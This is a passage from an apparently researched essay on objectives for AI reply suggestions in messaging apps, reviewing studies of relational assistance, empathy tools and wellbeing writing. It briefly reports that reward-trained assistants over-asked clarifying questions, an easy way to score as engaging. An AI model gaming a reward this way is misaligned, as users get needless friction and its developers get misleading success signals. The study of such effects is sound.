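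The team could also pick the reply with the highest relationship score among those with an acceptance of at least 0.15, which rules out C and selects B. Under this rule, acceptance matters a great deal just below the threshold and not at all above it. The rule is the easiest to explain, but the choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of λ. A threshold of 0.10 would select C, and one of 0.25 would select A.

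Data can improve the estimates of acceptance and of the relationship score, but the team has to choose λ, because it represents how much the team thinks a friendship is worth in taps. If the team tuned λ in live experiments to get the most clicks, as Google did with the bonus for common replies, λ would end up below 0.2 and the app would show A. Setting λ to zero is also a value judgement. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, argue that ranking feeds by clicks, shares and likes favours values such as novelty and enjoyment. The team should therefore include λ, or the threshold, in its written statement of the goal. Otherwise an engineer may change it a year later to fix a dip in usage, without realising it was a deliberate choice.

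### When to show nothing

The product rule treats an ignored suggestion as worth nothing, but a user who ignores the suggestions will often type a reply, and it may be a good one. Suppose the user's own reply would score 0.6. The benefit of showing a suggestion is then:

acceptance × (relationship if sent − 0.6)

For A this is 0.30 × (0.10 − 0.60) = −0.15. For B it is −0.022, and for C it is +0.03. B won under the product and the threshold, but here it does slightly worse than showing no suggestion, because it sometimes replaces a better reply that the user would have written. If the user would otherwise not have answered, the 0.6 becomes zero and B wins again. The team can estimate the 0.6 by hiding suggestions for a small random share of messages and collecting the same ratings. The calculation assumes that suggestions don't influence people who ignore them, which the autocomplete experiments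 give some reason to doubt.

Existing systems mostly decide whether to show a suggestion by predicting whether the user will accept it. Jackson and colleagues describe a filter in an earlier version of GitHub Copilot that used 11 facts about the situation, such as whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if its score fell below 15%. Mozannar, Bansal and Fourney (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used data from 535 programmers to show that such a filter can hide many suggestions that people would have rejected. They also found that using acceptance as the reward for choosing what to display can lower the quality of the suggestions. A filter like this would still show "No problem!", because people accept it readily.

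Whether the AI stays silent can also depend on what the writer is doing. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out that a writer who pauses may be concentrating, stuck or rereading. In their tool, an event such as a pause prompts a check, and the AI offers help only if a condition the user has written also holds, for example that a claim lacks evidence. Sixteen people used the tool for a week and often ignored its suggestions to keep their flow. They found the help less intrusive when it appeared as a small visual cue and didn't tell them what to do.

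That last finding is about the form of help. The messaging app could show its hint about the rough day as a small marker beside the friend's message. Changing the form takes more design work than changing λ, but it can remove some ranking questions, such as whether to show B or C. The team still has to choose which part of the message to point out.

### Rewards for whole conversations

Training by reward changes the model itself. Each reply the model generates is given a numerical reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. If the reward is 1 when the user taps a suggestion and 0 otherwise, "No problem!" gets its full reward as soon as the user taps it, and the friend's response doesn't change that reward.

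Waiting for a better signal is slow. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours for each training step, because it has to give users the new model and collect their reactions. If the messaging team waited for its next-day question, each step would take more than a day, and a hundred steps would take over three months. Researchers therefore often use language models to simulate the people involved.

Wu and colleagues' method for training writing, coding and maths assistants works as follows. The assistant drafts a reply. A second language model plays the user, with a goal that the assistant can't see, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns. They do this several times, since the conversation could go in different directions. The reward for the reply is the average score of these possible conversations, and each conversation's score is:

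task score − min(k × tokens, 1) + judge's score

The task score measures how close the final result is to a known good answer. The second part is a length penalty capped at 1, with k setting its severity. The judge's score is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

A messaging team could replace the task score with a relationship score and simulate the friend as well. In three simulated continuations of C, the friend might open up twice (0.9 each) and brush off the question once (0.3), giving C an average of 0.7 before any penalty. If the team scored C alone, it would have to guess the friend's reaction from two words.

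In simulated tests, Wu and colleagues' trained models did 18.5% better on the tasks than the best untrained comparison, and the judge rated them 46.3% more interactive. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between quality and the amount of computation, and rewards based only on the immediate reply did worse. In a study of 201 online workers who each wrote a document with an AI assistant, those who had the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the original and took 10.4% less time.

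As a side effect, the training also made the model ask for clarification more often when questions were already clear. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, and on about 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. Some users in the main study complained that it asked for information they had already given. The model was rewarded partly for being engaging, and asking questions is an easy way to seem engaging.

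Wu and colleagues' reward covers only the user and the assistant. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the problem of the two friends in *SocialRL*. They trained small models to play characters who have a private goal in a conversation, such as getting a slow board game player to hurry up without offending him. After each turn, a judge model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six qualities, including how well the reply handles the other person's feelings and dignity. Each quality's score is the share of its criteria passed, and the turn's reward is a weighted average of the six scores. The judge adjusts the weights during the conversation, giving more weight to rapport at the start and to the goal in the middle. At the end, the model receives a further reward if it achieved the goal.

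Wang and colleagues retrained the model with parts left out to see what each part contributed. GPT-5.5 played the other person, and a judge model rated, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much that person's opinion of the character had changed.

| Training | Goal achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Full reward | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| Full reward without the score for handling feelings | 61.8% | 0.401 |
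| Only the reward at the end | 53.2% | 0.460 |

Without the score for handling feelings, the model achieved its goal almost as often, but it handled the relationship worse than it had before training. A team that measured only how often the model achieved its goal would have missed this decline and considered the launch a success.

With written criteria, a person can see why a reply scored well, so the reward is easy to inspect even though the trained model isn't. But the reward still contains a version of λ. Wang and colleagues multiplied the turn-by-turn scores by 0.3 and the final reward by 1, and they chose those weights by testing which performed best. Choosing weights this way is reasonable for a benchmark, but in a product it would hide the team's main value judgement in a technical search.

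In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) score each line of a conversation after the conversation ends. A judge model reads the whole exchange and gives each line a share of credit from 0 to 1, which is multiplied by the final score. This helps because a line's value often becomes clear only later. Models trained on these labels scored 7.81 out of 10 for achieving their goals, compared with 6.69 for models trained on labels from a judge that saw only the conversation up to the line it was rating.

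Yu and colleagues' reward averages scores for the goal, the relationship and the exchange of knowledge. Adding the last two raised goal achievement from 7.21 to 7.81 when GPT-4o did the scoring, but only from 5.80 to 5.89 when people did. People still preferred both versions to an older method, so the training had some benefit. The difference between these gains is one reason for a team to check a reward against people's ratings before relying on it, and the section on misleading measures describes others.

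### What simulated users leave out

Training with simulated users is cheap and doesn't tire or harm anyone, but they may not behave like real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same small assistant with different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to play a user, and another was a model they had trained on real people's messages to chatbots. They then asked 283 people to write with two assistants side by side and choose the better response at each turn.

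The assistant trained with the role-playing model improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator. But people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1% of the time. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative, predictable and well organised, so the first assistant had probably learned to help a kind of person who is rare in real life. Giving the role-players personality traits, such as impatience, helped somewhat in automated tests, but using larger models as role-players made no significant difference.

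Wu and colleagues also used role-playing simulators, and real people did like their assistant better. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Wu and colleagues trained a larger model with a different reward and asked people for ratings instead of side-by-side choices. Together, the results suggest that training with role-players can work, but that success in simulation is weak evidence that it has worked.

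The problem is likely to be worse for a simulated friend. A cooperative role-player will probably welcome "What happened?" every time, and the app will learn to suggest prying questions. A more realistic simulator would need training on real private chats, including messages from people who never agreed to take part. Even then, it couldn't show whether a friend grows suspicious after months of unusually thoughtful replies, because it has no history of friendship with the user.

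### Letting users set the goal

Users can also choose the weights themselves. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built sliders that let people weight their social media feeds by 19 basic human values, such as caring and achievement, taken from a psychological theory. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, and the software ranks posts by the weighted sum of these ratings. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could tell the reordered version of their own Twitter/X feed from the usual one, though this became harder as they combined more values.

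The messaging app should therefore probably offer two or three settings instead of 19. Its users would also see much less evidence of what a setting does than users of a feed, because the app shows only a few short replies at a time. A preview could help by showing how the suggestions for the same message change as the user moves a slider from "keep it short" to "be warm". The team would still choose each slider's range.

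One setting for all conversations won't be enough, because the same person may want to be warm with a sister and brief with a landlord. *SocializeChat* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that suggests sentences for older people with speech impairments. The user enters personal memories, lists preferred topics for each conversation partner and rates their closeness as average, familiar or very familiar. The prompt then controls how much personal detail the suggestions include. If the partner mentions a trip to the park, a suggestion for an average acquaintance says only that the user likes parks, while one for a very familiar partner mentions the user's visits to a temple there.

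Of the 16 people who tried it, 11 stressed that suggestions should reflect closeness, and only two said the suggestions didn't match what they wanted to say. The study had no version without the closeness setting for comparison, so it can't show how much that setting helped. It does show that a system needs little information about a recipient to vary its suggestions.

For the dinner message, the app would need to know roughly how close the two friends are and whether this friend likes to be asked about bad days. It could get this information in three ways:

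- The user enters it. This is the most open method, but it takes effort, and the entry may be out of date after an argument.
- The app infers it from past behaviour. Smart Reply's trigger already used signals such as whether the sender was in the user's address book and whether the user had replied to them before. Inferring how someone likes to be comforted would mean analysing the private messages of a person who never chose the tool.
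- The friend supplies it, for example through a setting that says "ask me about it" or "give me space". Only this method records the friend's own wishes, but it works only for friends who use the app and are willing to share them.

A user may mark someone as very familiar who doesn't feel equally close to them. The app would then suggest sending "What happened?" to a person who finds it intrusive. If the team has only the user's view of the relationship, it could let closeness determine whether that question appears among several suggested replies, but not whether it appears first.

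## Suggestions designed to improve relationships

Several research teams have built a social goal into writing suggestions and tested them on people. Their experiments compare individual assistance, which bases suggestions only on the writer's views and aims, with relational assistance, which also takes into account the views of the people addressed. For the dinner message, individual assistance might infer that the user is busy and suggest "No problem!", while relational assistance would also consider that the friend has had a rough day and may want to talk.

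### Early experiments on empathy and political argument

Researchers were testing social goals for writing suggestions before ChatGPT came out. On the online platform TalkLife, people with mental health problems get support from other, mostly untrained members. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) asked 300 of these supporters to answer ten real posts each. They gave everyone a short lesson on empathy and randomly assigned some of them to use a writing assistant called HAILEY.

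HAILEY suggests sentences to add or replace in the supporter's draft to make it more empathic. In one example, someone writes that their job is getting more stressful every day, and the supporter answers "Don't worry! I'm there for you." HAILEY suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!"

Other TalkLife users then compared replies from the two groups. They found the assisted reply more empathic 47% of the time and the unassisted one 37% of the time, and rated the rest equal. A program that scores empathy from 0 to 6 gave the assisted replies an average of 1.77 and the others 1.48. Sharma and colleagues report this as a 19.6% increase, which is only 0.29 points on that scale.

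Supporters who said they found the task difficult seemed to gain the most. They scored 1.25 without HAILEY and 1.74 with it, close to the score of the other supporters who had it. But the researchers asked about difficulty at the end, when using HAILEY could already have changed how difficult the task seemed, so the people being compared may differ in other ways. Supporters who had HAILEY but never consulted it scored 1.13, lower than those who had no assistant. Sharma and colleagues suggest that consulting it could have helped them, but people who ignore an offer of help may also be making less effort.

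The researchers left the original posters out of the experiment for safety, so no poster rated the replies. The experiment therefore measured how much empathy a reply expressed but not whether the poster felt better understood.

Later studies of similar tools have looked more closely at the supporters' experience. In *PeerPen* (2026), 15 supporters found that AI help made writing somewhat less of a strain, but they wanted to decide for themselves what to say and how to say it. They also worried about how AI involvement would affect trust in the community. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), one supporter thought some suggestions were better than anything they would have typed. Another wanted the system to take over the conversation during short breaks. This would relieve a tired supporter, but the person seeking support would be talking to a machine, possibly without knowing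 it.

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested AI writing suggestions with a social goal. They paired 1,574 Americans with someone who held a different view on gun laws and asked them to chat. In some pairs, one person had a GPT-3 assistant that held back every other message they wrote and offered three ways to reword it. One restated the partner's point, one affirmed that the partner's view was legitimate without agreeing with it, and one was more polite. All three were meant to keep the writer's position. People accepted a rewording about two thirds of the time.

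The users' partners benefited most. Partners of people who received at least one set of rewordings rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood, and they became about 2.5 points more willing to listen to political opponents in general. The people who had the assistant also became more willing to listen, but they didn't rate the conversation higher. A company that surveyed only its own users about their chats would have missed most of the improvement.

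The assistant didn't move either person's views on gun laws any more than an ordinary chat did, as the researchers intended. When they contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no evidence that the benefits had lasted. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, also found that wording affects how people respond more than what they believe. They used a language model to vary political arguments and collected people's replies. Arguments that combined better justification, a better tone and more willingness to compromise made a high-quality reply about 1.6 to 2 times as likely, but didn't change political attitudes.

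### Cooperation after a conversation

Questionnaires are a weak test here because people can say a chat went well without giving anything up. In *Relational AI*, Claggett, Kraut and Shirado (2025) therefore had people play a game with something at stake. They paired 482 participants with partners who either shared their views or held different ones. Some pairs chatted without AI, while others received either personalised or relational suggestions. For personalised suggestions, the researchers gave GPT-4 the user's survey answers. For relational suggestions, they also told it whether the partner agreed with the user.

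After the chat, each pair played a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Cooperating therefore makes sense only for someone who cares about the other player or about doing the right thing, so it is decent evidence of goodwill.

Personalised suggestions widened the gap in cooperation between pairs who agreed and pairs who didn't. Relational suggestions closed this gap by raising cooperation between people who disagreed to the level of those who agreed. In *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, Shirado (2025) said that relational assistance "doesn't change what you say, but how you say it".

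In the same talk, Shirado described an earlier experiment on driving that helps explain why assistance for one person can harm a pair. Two people steered small robot cars toward each other on a miniature road for ten rounds, and earned more money the sooner they reached the other side. Without assistance, drivers could learn to take turns giving way. Automatic steering, which swerved for them when a crash was close, discouraged turn-taking, and people kept driving selfishly after the researchers turned it off. Drivers were about equally satisfied with and without the assistance, so asking how satisfied they were wouldn't have revealed the problem.

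Making messages sound nicer may not be enough to improve relationships. In *Just You, Me, and ChatGPT*, a Princeton student thesis, players exchanged messages before a series of economic games. When a language model edited the messages for tone and clarity, players earned less in games that depended on trust. The losses were largest in prisoner's dilemmas where betrayal was especially tempting. One possible reason is that editing makes every message sound equally sincere, so players can't use sincerity to judge whom to trust.

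### Choosing whom to talk to

*From Social Division to Cohesion with AI Message Suggestions* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) is the most thorough comparison so far of individual and relational assistance. Participants could also leave a conversation, as people can in real life. The experiment had 711 participants in 80 online sessions, including an addition published in a 2026 revision.

Each session had 6 to 15 people, whom the researchers divided into groups of two to four. Each group discussed whichever political topic that session's members disagreed about most, such as immigration or COVID-19 restrictions, and didn't have to reach an agreement. After three minutes, everyone could stay in their group, join another or start a new one. They did this for four rounds.

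In 20 of the sessions, people wrote without help. In another 40, GPT-4o suggested a new message each time somebody in the group posted one, and people could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. Half of these 40 sessions had individual assistance and half had relational assistance.

The prompt for individual assistance contained the participant's stance and instructed the model to reinforce it "even if it is divisive" and not to seek compromise. The prompt for relational assistance also contained the other members' stances. It instructed the model to stay consistent with the participant's view while acknowledging other people's points, finding common ground or using a cooperative tone. For example, a participant who opposed stricter immigration rules might get an individual suggestion that "fear-driven narratives only distract" from practical solutions. In a group that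 mostly disagreed with the participant, a relational suggestion was that children's safety was important but migrants could enrich the community too.

So the prompts differed both in the information they gave the model and in how aggressively it was instructed to argue. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed another prompt that asked for a cooperative tone without supplying anyone else's stance. An ordinary reply suggester also isn't instructed to be divisive, so the results for individual assistance may be worse than a typical product would produce. Both prompts, including the relational one, instructed the model to "challenge or assert confidently" halfway through a discussion, which is odd for a tool meant to find common ground.

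Huq and colleagues measured segregation with a statistic called assortativity. It is the correlation between the stances of people who share a group:

assortativity = Σ(xᵢ − m)(xⱼ − m) / Σ(xᵢ − m)²

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the stances of two people in the same group, on a scale from −3 to 3, and m is the average stance across all such pairs. Both sums count every pair twice, once in each direction. A high score means people mostly share groups with those who agree with them.

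Suppose a session has four people, two with a stance of 3 and two with a stance of −3. Assortativity is 1 if they split into pairs who agree and −1 if they split into pairs who disagree. If all four join one group, each person has one ally and two opponents, and assortativity is −1/3. Perfect mixing in such a small session therefore gives a negative score rather than zero, which is one reason to compare each session with its own first round, as the researchers did.

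The table gives the main results. The first two rows are the trend without help plus the estimated effect of each kind of assistance.

| | No help | Individual assistance | Relational assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in assortativity per round | +0.017 | +0.007 | −0.039 |
| Growth per round in the distance between groups' stances | 0.108 | 0.292 | 0.048 |
| Share of messages that AI wrote | None | 45.1% | 37.0% |
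| Total messages, compared with no help | | Up to 37.9% more | Up to 20.0% more |
| Participants who used no suggestions | | 18.1% | 25.5% |

With relational assistance, assortativity fell by an average of 0.135 over the four rounds. It fell by 0.056 more per round than with no help (95% interval 0.017 to 0.095). With individual assistance, it fell by only 0.010 more per round than with no help, and the interval easily includes zero. The difference between the two kinds of assistance is probably also real, since a rough calculation from these intervals puts it at a little over twice its standard error. But there were only 20 sessions of each kind, and people in the same session influence one another, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from several hundred independent participants.

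Huq and colleagues found that the distance between different groups' stances grew significantly faster with individual assistance than without help. Their main measure of segregation barely changed, so they went too far in the 2025 version when they wrote that individual assistance led people to segregate into like-minded groups. People with individual assistance also talked to more partners, apparently because many gathered in one large group while others drifted away from it.

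Relational assistance worked by changing which groups people left and joined, rather than by changing their minds. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point, and about a third switched groups after each round, both with and without assistance.

Tone is the most likely explanation. Without suggestions, people wrote less positive messages when the others in their group disagreed with them more. Relational suggestions nearly cancelled this effect. Even the messages people typed themselves became slightly more positive, whereas in Hohenstein and colleagues' second experiment on smart replies, the tone of people's own typing stayed much the same. Groups that exchanged many positive messages tended to have a wider range of opinions in the next round, but this is only a correlation because the researchers randomised the suggestions and not the tone of the groups. They also measured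 tone mainly with VADER, the word-list program, which can rate cheerful wording as positive even when there is no goodwill behind it.

The share of messages that used a suggestion, which is close to the measure Google reported for Smart Reply, would have favoured the system that was worse for relationships. Individual assistance had the higher share and also produced more messages. People probably find it easier to send a sentence claiming they are right than one conceding a point to the other side. If the messaging team chose between two prompts by this measure, it could discard the one that was better for relationships.

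People who declined the suggestions were still affected by them, because someone who turns suggestions off in a group chat still reads messages that others wrote with them. The heaviest users sent the most messages, so their AI's tone could spread through the group. How much a person used the AI had no significant relationship with how varied the opinions around them became.

### Why not just ask people to be considerate?

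A reminder would be cheaper than a language model and would leave all the writing to the user. Huq and colleagues tested one in May 2026 with 154 people in 20 further sessions. These participants got no suggestions, but their screen always showed an instruction to express their opinion while acknowledging others' points, finding common ground and using a cooperative tone.

Their messages were slightly more positive than those of people without help, but the researchers detected no effect on segregation, with assortativity changing by 0.0005 per round. The relational suggestions reduced assortativity by 0.041 more per round than the instruction did, with a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.067.

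This comparison is less reliable than the others because the main experiment ran ten months earlier, in July and August 2025, so the researchers couldn't randomly assign people between the two sessions. The political mood or the kind of person who signs up for online studies may have changed in that time. Still, it's plausible that people know they should be considerate but have trouble doing it in the middle of an argument. A suggestion turns the principle into a sentence that's ready to send. It also adapts to the conversation and saves effort, but the experiment can't show which of these advantages matters most.

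The result is somewhat discouraging for the messaging app's hints, since "Your friend mentioned a rough day" is closer to an instruction than to a finished reply. But the hint refers to a particular message and appears only when relevant, while Huq and colleagues' instruction was general and never changed. People may soon stop noticing a sentence that is always there. The experiment did not test hints about particular messages.

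### Advice instead of wording

Some people already ask AI for relationship advice and then write the messages themselves. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, call this AI-guided communication. They interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle situations with partners, relatives or friends. Participants usually first asked it to analyse what had happened and what the other person might be feeling, then asked for ideas or rehearsed the conversation.

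For example, one participant had lost all their money in a scam and felt that their parents blamed them. The AI suggested that the parents were probably worried. The participant then told their parents how the reaction had felt, and the parents were understanding. Other participants said the analysis mainly calmed them down, so they were less likely to say something hurtful.

About half of the participants nevertheless said AI had little or no effect on their relationships. One said it hadn't made theirs better, "but at least it hasn't made it worse". Most of these people still wanted to use it, because it helped with their emotions or with a particular conversation. The other half thought it had helped their relationships, and several of them came to use it less. Some had learned enough to manage without it, including one man who said he could now handle similar situations on his own. Others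 had cut down because they feared becoming dependent on it.

If these accounts are accurate, a company that measured only usage would count some of the people it helped most as lost customers. But interviews can't establish that AI improved anything, and people may misremember where they learned a skill. Wan and Hwang recruited people who had already chosen to ask AI for this kind of advice, and they didn't interview the partners and parents. A participant may feel much more understanding without seeming so to the other person.

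### Authenticity and the recipient's consent

In *From Text to Self* (2024), Fu, Foell and colleagues asked people to keep a diary for a week while they used AI tools to modify real messages. Participants said the tools gave them confidence and helped them find the right words, but also made messages too long, unnatural or overemotional. They found the tools more suitable for formal relationships than informal ones, and more useful when a lot was at stake. This suggests the tools are poorly suited to replying to a friend who can't make dinner, since that message is informal and usually low-stakes.

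Wan and Hwang's participants made a similar distinction. They were happy for AI to write polite, error-free text at work, but with people close to them they wanted ideas from it and preferred to find their own words. Some still worried about the consequences, and one wondered whether people who liked this participant's AI-assisted communication would accept "the real me" without it.

Most of Wan and Hwang's participants said they would take another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. One nearly cried on learning that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her. A few disagreed, and one called it a shortcut in building a relationship. Zhu and Molnar's participants reacted much less warmly to "Alex", an imagined sender whose emails came entirely from AI. The difference may be partly because Wan and Hwang interviewed only people who used AI this way themselves, and partly because asking for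 advice, as the mother did, takes some thought. Wan and Hwang cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which people saw less effort in messages that AI had written or modified, which could lower their satisfaction with the relationship.

Recipients will therefore probably mind less if the AI gives the writer a hint than if it writes the whole reply, even if the AI's reply is better. *PeerPen* reached much the same conclusion about peer support, where the way someone writes a response affects what it means to the recipient.

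Suggestions designed to improve relationships also raise a problem of consent, because the system needs information about the recipient. Huq and colleagues' participants chose to join a study and filled in a survey about their opinions as part of it. A friend on a messaging app hasn't agreed to share information with the system, so they need some protection that doesn't depend on the user's settings.

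One reasonable limit is for the app to use only what the friend has said in the current conversation and to keep no profile of the friend. Those messages would be enough to detect the rough day. The user can already see them, so the app gets no information that the friend hasn't chosen to tell the user, although the friend may still object to a company's software processing the messages.

### When politeness hides a conflict

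A system that makes conversations more pleasant can also make it harder to say that something is wrong. Participants in Wan and Hwang's study agreed that AI tended to recommend avoiding or calming conflicts. Many liked this, but a few thought it could hide deeper problems in a relationship.

One of their cases shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. A blind participant wanted to attend his grandfather's funeral, but his parents refused to let him. He thought they saw him as a burden. The AI suggested that they feared the grief would overwhelm him and that he might not be safe in a crowd. He found this convincing, became more willing to talk to them and said it brought the family closer.

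That explanation may well have been right, but the AI had heard only his side and couldn't know what his parents were thinking. Even if they meant well, he might have had good reason to object to their decision. A charitable explanation can help someone raise an objection with their family, but it can also persuade them that they don't need to.

Writing suggestions can make messages more polite without removing disagreement. Argyle and colleagues asked their assistant to keep each writer's position, and people's views on gun laws stayed as far apart as after an ordinary chat. They also checked that the rewordings covered the same topics as the original messages. But a check like that would probably miss some changes that matter between friends, such as rewording "I'm annoyed that you cancelled dinner again" as "No worries about dinner!", because both messages are about the same topic.

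The most considerate message is sometimes unwelcome. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?*, interviewed 21 people who had ended a romance or a close friendship. Before the breakup, they needed honest outside opinions and, if they decided to go ahead, encouragement. During it, they needed to communicate directly and clearly. Some imagined that AI could help with wording and tone, but a tool that softened every sentence could leave the other person unsure whether the relationship was over.

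Mixing with people who disagree isn't always good. Huq and colleagues point out that staying in a conversation can expose someone to harassment, misinformation or a person with power over them. In their experiment, leaving a group was easy and had no lasting consequences. A suggestion that does little harm when it helps someone put up with an unpleasant stranger for three more minutes could do more harm if it helps them put up with an unpleasant partner for years.

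The messaging team could partly address this by requiring suggestions to preserve the user's complaints, refusals and requests. If the user types "This is the third time you've cancelled", the app could suggest adding "and I miss seeing you", but it shouldn't offer to replace the sentence with "No problem!" This rule can't help before the user has typed anything, because the app can't know whether they have a complaint. In that case, it should offer at least one reply that doesn't say everything is fine, such as "That's a shame, I was looking forward to it."

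### From strangers to friends and couples

None of the experiments in this section that randomly assigned suggestions tested them between friends or couples. Most participants were strangers who met for a few minutes, and many were chosen because they disagreed about politics. There are some reasons to expect similar effects between friends, who also argue, write worse messages when they are angry, and presumably like to feel heard.

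Strangers in an online study can judge each other only by the text, but someone who receives an unusually gracious message from a friend can compare it with years of other messages, and may wonder what has happened or who wrote it. Friends can also phone, or bring the subject up the next time they meet. Any one suggestion is therefore likely to have a smaller effect between friends, while appearing insincere could do more harm.

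Staying also means something different in close relationships. Huq and colleagues' participants who stayed in a mixed group chose it over other groups they could join with a click. Friends and couples often stay together through bad conversations because of affection, shared children or a lease. A suggestion system could therefore improve such a relationship without increasing contact, or damage it while the two people kept texting for months.

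Political opponents and friends also tend to need different things. Opponents achieve quite a lot if they stay civil and keep talking. Most friends can already do that, and a friend who had a rough day probably wants attention from a particular person. An assistant can suggest civil wording without knowing much about either person, but it can't supply the user's interest in the friend.

The results are most relevant to large group chats whose members hardly know one another, such as neighbours arguing about parking. Members of these groups disagree in public and can leave easily. The team left such chats out of its written goal, but if it wants to offer relational suggestions anywhere based on this evidence, they are a better place to start than a conversation between two old friends.

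## Suggestions designed to support wellbeing

People sometimes write for their own benefit, to work out what they feel or to remember what is good in their lives. The effort may be what helps them, so a tool that reduces it may also reduce the benefit. Saving effort does no harm when someone taps a button to confirm a time, but a person who keeps a diary to get over a bad year won't gain much if software fills it in.

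In an experiment by Pennebaker and Beall, people wrote about a traumatic event for 15 minutes a day over four days, and their physical health was better six months later, according to *Exploring the use of AI text-to-image generation to downregulate negative emotions*. *The Words That Can't Be Shared* (2026) describes a common pattern of short-term distress and long-term benefits. One explanation for the benefits is that writers have to put an experience in order and decide what it means. An AI that supplies the sentences could end up doing this for them. However, a meta-analysis of 39 randomised trials found that this kind of writing did little for depressive symptoms and sometimes made people worse.

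Ease and immediate mood are therefore risky objectives for a wellbeing tool, because writing that helps someone may be slow and may leave them upset for the rest of the evening.

### The gratitude-writing experiment

Gratitude writing is a gentler exercise in which people reflect on what they are thankful for or write a letter to someone they want to thank. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (November 2026), Bui, Salavath and colleagues randomly assigned 401 people, most of them recruited through a website for paid studies, to write a letter or a reflection. They also randomly assigned each person to co-writing, in which the AI supplies words, or scaffolding, in which it asks questions and the person does the writing. Each of the four groups had 92 to 107 people. Everyone wrote for at least 15 minutes with Ami, an assistant built on GPT-4o, and filled in the same wellbeing questionnaires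 before and after.

In the co-writing version, a few words of faded text appeared whenever the person stopped typing for about a second. They could press Tab to accept the text, Escape to dismiss it, or keep typing. After one person typed "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", Ami suggested "thank you for always being there for me." The prompt specified 5 to 15 words that sounded like what the person would naturally type next. This objective is much like Smart Compose's and doesn't mention wellbeing. The person could also click a button to see advice in a side panel, such as to include a specific memory.

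When a person hadn't typed for 20 seconds, the scaffolding version showed a question in the side panel, such as "How has your friendship influenced or enhanced your experience with your hobby?" People could also ask for a question at any time. Ami never put words into the text. The model received a list of its earlier questions so that it wouldn't repeat them.

The table shows how scores changed across all four groups. The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes.

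| Measure | Possible scores | Average change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 5 to 35 | +1.44 | 0.38 |
| General tendency to feel grateful | 6 to 42 | +0.63 | 0.17 |
| Positive feelings | 6 to 30 | +1.59 | 0.46 |
| Negative feelings | 6 to 30 | +1.11 | 0.31 |
| Positive minus negative feelings | −24 to 24 | +0.46 (not significant) | 0.09 |
| Feeling moved or inspired by goodness | 1 to 9 | +0.71 | 0.63 |

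Most measures of wellbeing improved, but negative feelings rose too, perhaps because remembering what a parent gave up can hurt. Life satisfaction rose even though people's lives can't have improved much in 15 minutes, so the writing probably changed what they had in mind when they answered.

No group wrote without AI, so these results can't show that AI help improves wellbeing. People might have gained just as much from writing unaided, and after a gratitude exercise they could guess which answers the researchers hoped for. Adding a group that did the same exercise without AI would have shown what the AI contributed, and the effect of the exercise itself could have been measured against a group writing about a neutral topic. *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations*, a review of writing exercises without AI, found that time management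 was the most common neutral topic.

### Supplying words or asking questions

Of the two kinds of help, co-writing did better than scaffolding on immediate mood. The balance of positive over negative feelings rose by 0.83 to 1.55 points with co-writing, depending on the exercise, and stayed the same or fell by up to 0.46 points with scaffolding. Positive feelings also rose more with co-writing. Bui and colleagues didn't adjust these tests for having six outcomes. With a simple correction, the result for the balance of feelings would just remain statistically significant (uncorrected p = 0.007), but the one for positive feelings wouldn't (uncorrected p = 0.037). Life satisfaction rose more with reflections than with letters, but the gain didn't depend on the kind of help.

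People also found co-writing slightly easier and more pleasant to use than scaffolding, with the kind of help explaining about 2% of the variation in those ratings. It explained about the same share of the variation when people used a slider to rate whether the text belonged to them or to the AI, but here the scaffolding group felt more ownership. Among people writing reflections, that group placed the slider 22 points closer to "me" on a 200-point scale. There was no clear difference among letter writers, and a separate five-question ownership scale showed no difference.

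The mood results are some evidence against the idea that effort is what helps, because the people who were given ready-made words felt at least as good afterwards. However, the experiment was a weak test of that idea. Nobody could submit before 15 minutes were up, so co-writing couldn't shorten the exercise as it might at home. Co-writers also accepted on average only 18% of Ami's suggestions in reflections and 12% in letters. Technical problems may have made scaffolding less effective, since 16% of its users said that Ami was offline, showed errors or never appeared, compared with 11% of co-writers. The two versions also differed in how long they waited and where the help appeared, so the results may not be due to whether Ami offered words or asked questions. And if the benefits of effort take weeks to appear, a single session would miss them.

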